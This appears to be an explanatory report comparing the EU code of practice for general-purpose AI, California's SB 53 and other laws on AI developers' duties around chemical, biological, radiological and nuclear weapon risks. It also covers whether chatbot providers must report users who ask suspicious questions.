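The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds developers of the most capable models whether they sign or not. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

The code requires signatories to assess the risk that a model will enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. That risk includes the model making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, develop, acquire, release, distribute or use such weapons or materials. The code lists "acquire" separately from "develop", so the plain meaning of "acquire" includes getting a weapon from someone else. A signatory that tested only for help with laboratory work would leave out part of the risk the code describes.

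Signatories must state in advance how much risk they will accept, apply safeguards, protect the model from theft and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Reports to the AI Office can contain details that the public never sees, so the lack of a published outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 does not prove that Anthropic broke its commitment.

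California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of those risks and describe how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest mistake like the one in Anthropic's February rating would probably be exempt.

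SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, giving expert-level help with the "creation or release" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law excludes information already publicly available in substantially similar form from other sources, so the definition includes a kind of baseline.

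A chemical attack could reach the figure of 50, which is far below the scale of the catastrophes Anthropic has in mind when it ranks biological weapons first. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense in its risk reports and addresses the legal definition in separate documents. A "low" rating in a risk report therefore does not refer to the risk that SB 53 defines.

Unlike the European code, the Californian law does not mention acquiring a weapon. Helping someone buy one seems to fall outside "creation", though helping them use it could count as help with its release. A court might read the law more broadly, but a developer that followed its wording closely would have little reason to test whether its model could help someone buy a finished weapon.

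### Reporting suspicious users

OpenAI suspended the people who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons but did not notify the authorities. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act contains a general duty to report users just for asking suspicious questions.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents as events such as harm that a catastrophic risk has already caused, or a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A user who asks how to make a weapon but has not yet hurt anyone does not fit the definition. The European code also concerns serious incidents, and gives developers ten days to report one that involves a death.

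Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' information must promptly inform the police if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is not settled whether a chatbot provider counts as a host, and the duty applies only once the company is aware of the information. US federal law allows but does not require communications companies to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency.

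Sellers of some chemicals face stricter reporting rules than chatbot companies. The EU requires businesses and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions in chemicals that people could use to make explosives, normally within 24 hours. A chatbot company has no clear duty to report the same customer to anyone, even if it has a far more detailed record of what the customer intends.

A broad duty to report would have drawbacks. Most people who ask about poisons are harmless, and companies afraid of penalties might report so many people that the police could not check them all properly. Novelists and worried parents might stop asking legitimate questions, and more careful plotters might switch to open-weight models on their own computers. A narrower duty could apply only when a user says they intend to kill or describes concrete steps towards doing so.

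A duty to report to the police would be particularly useful against someone trying to obtain a weapon through a network of contacts. A company sees only part of the plan and may reasonably take it for a fantasy. The police may already know that the person has been in contact with an extremist group or a smuggler, but without the company's report they have no reason to connect that contact with a plan to obtain a weapon.
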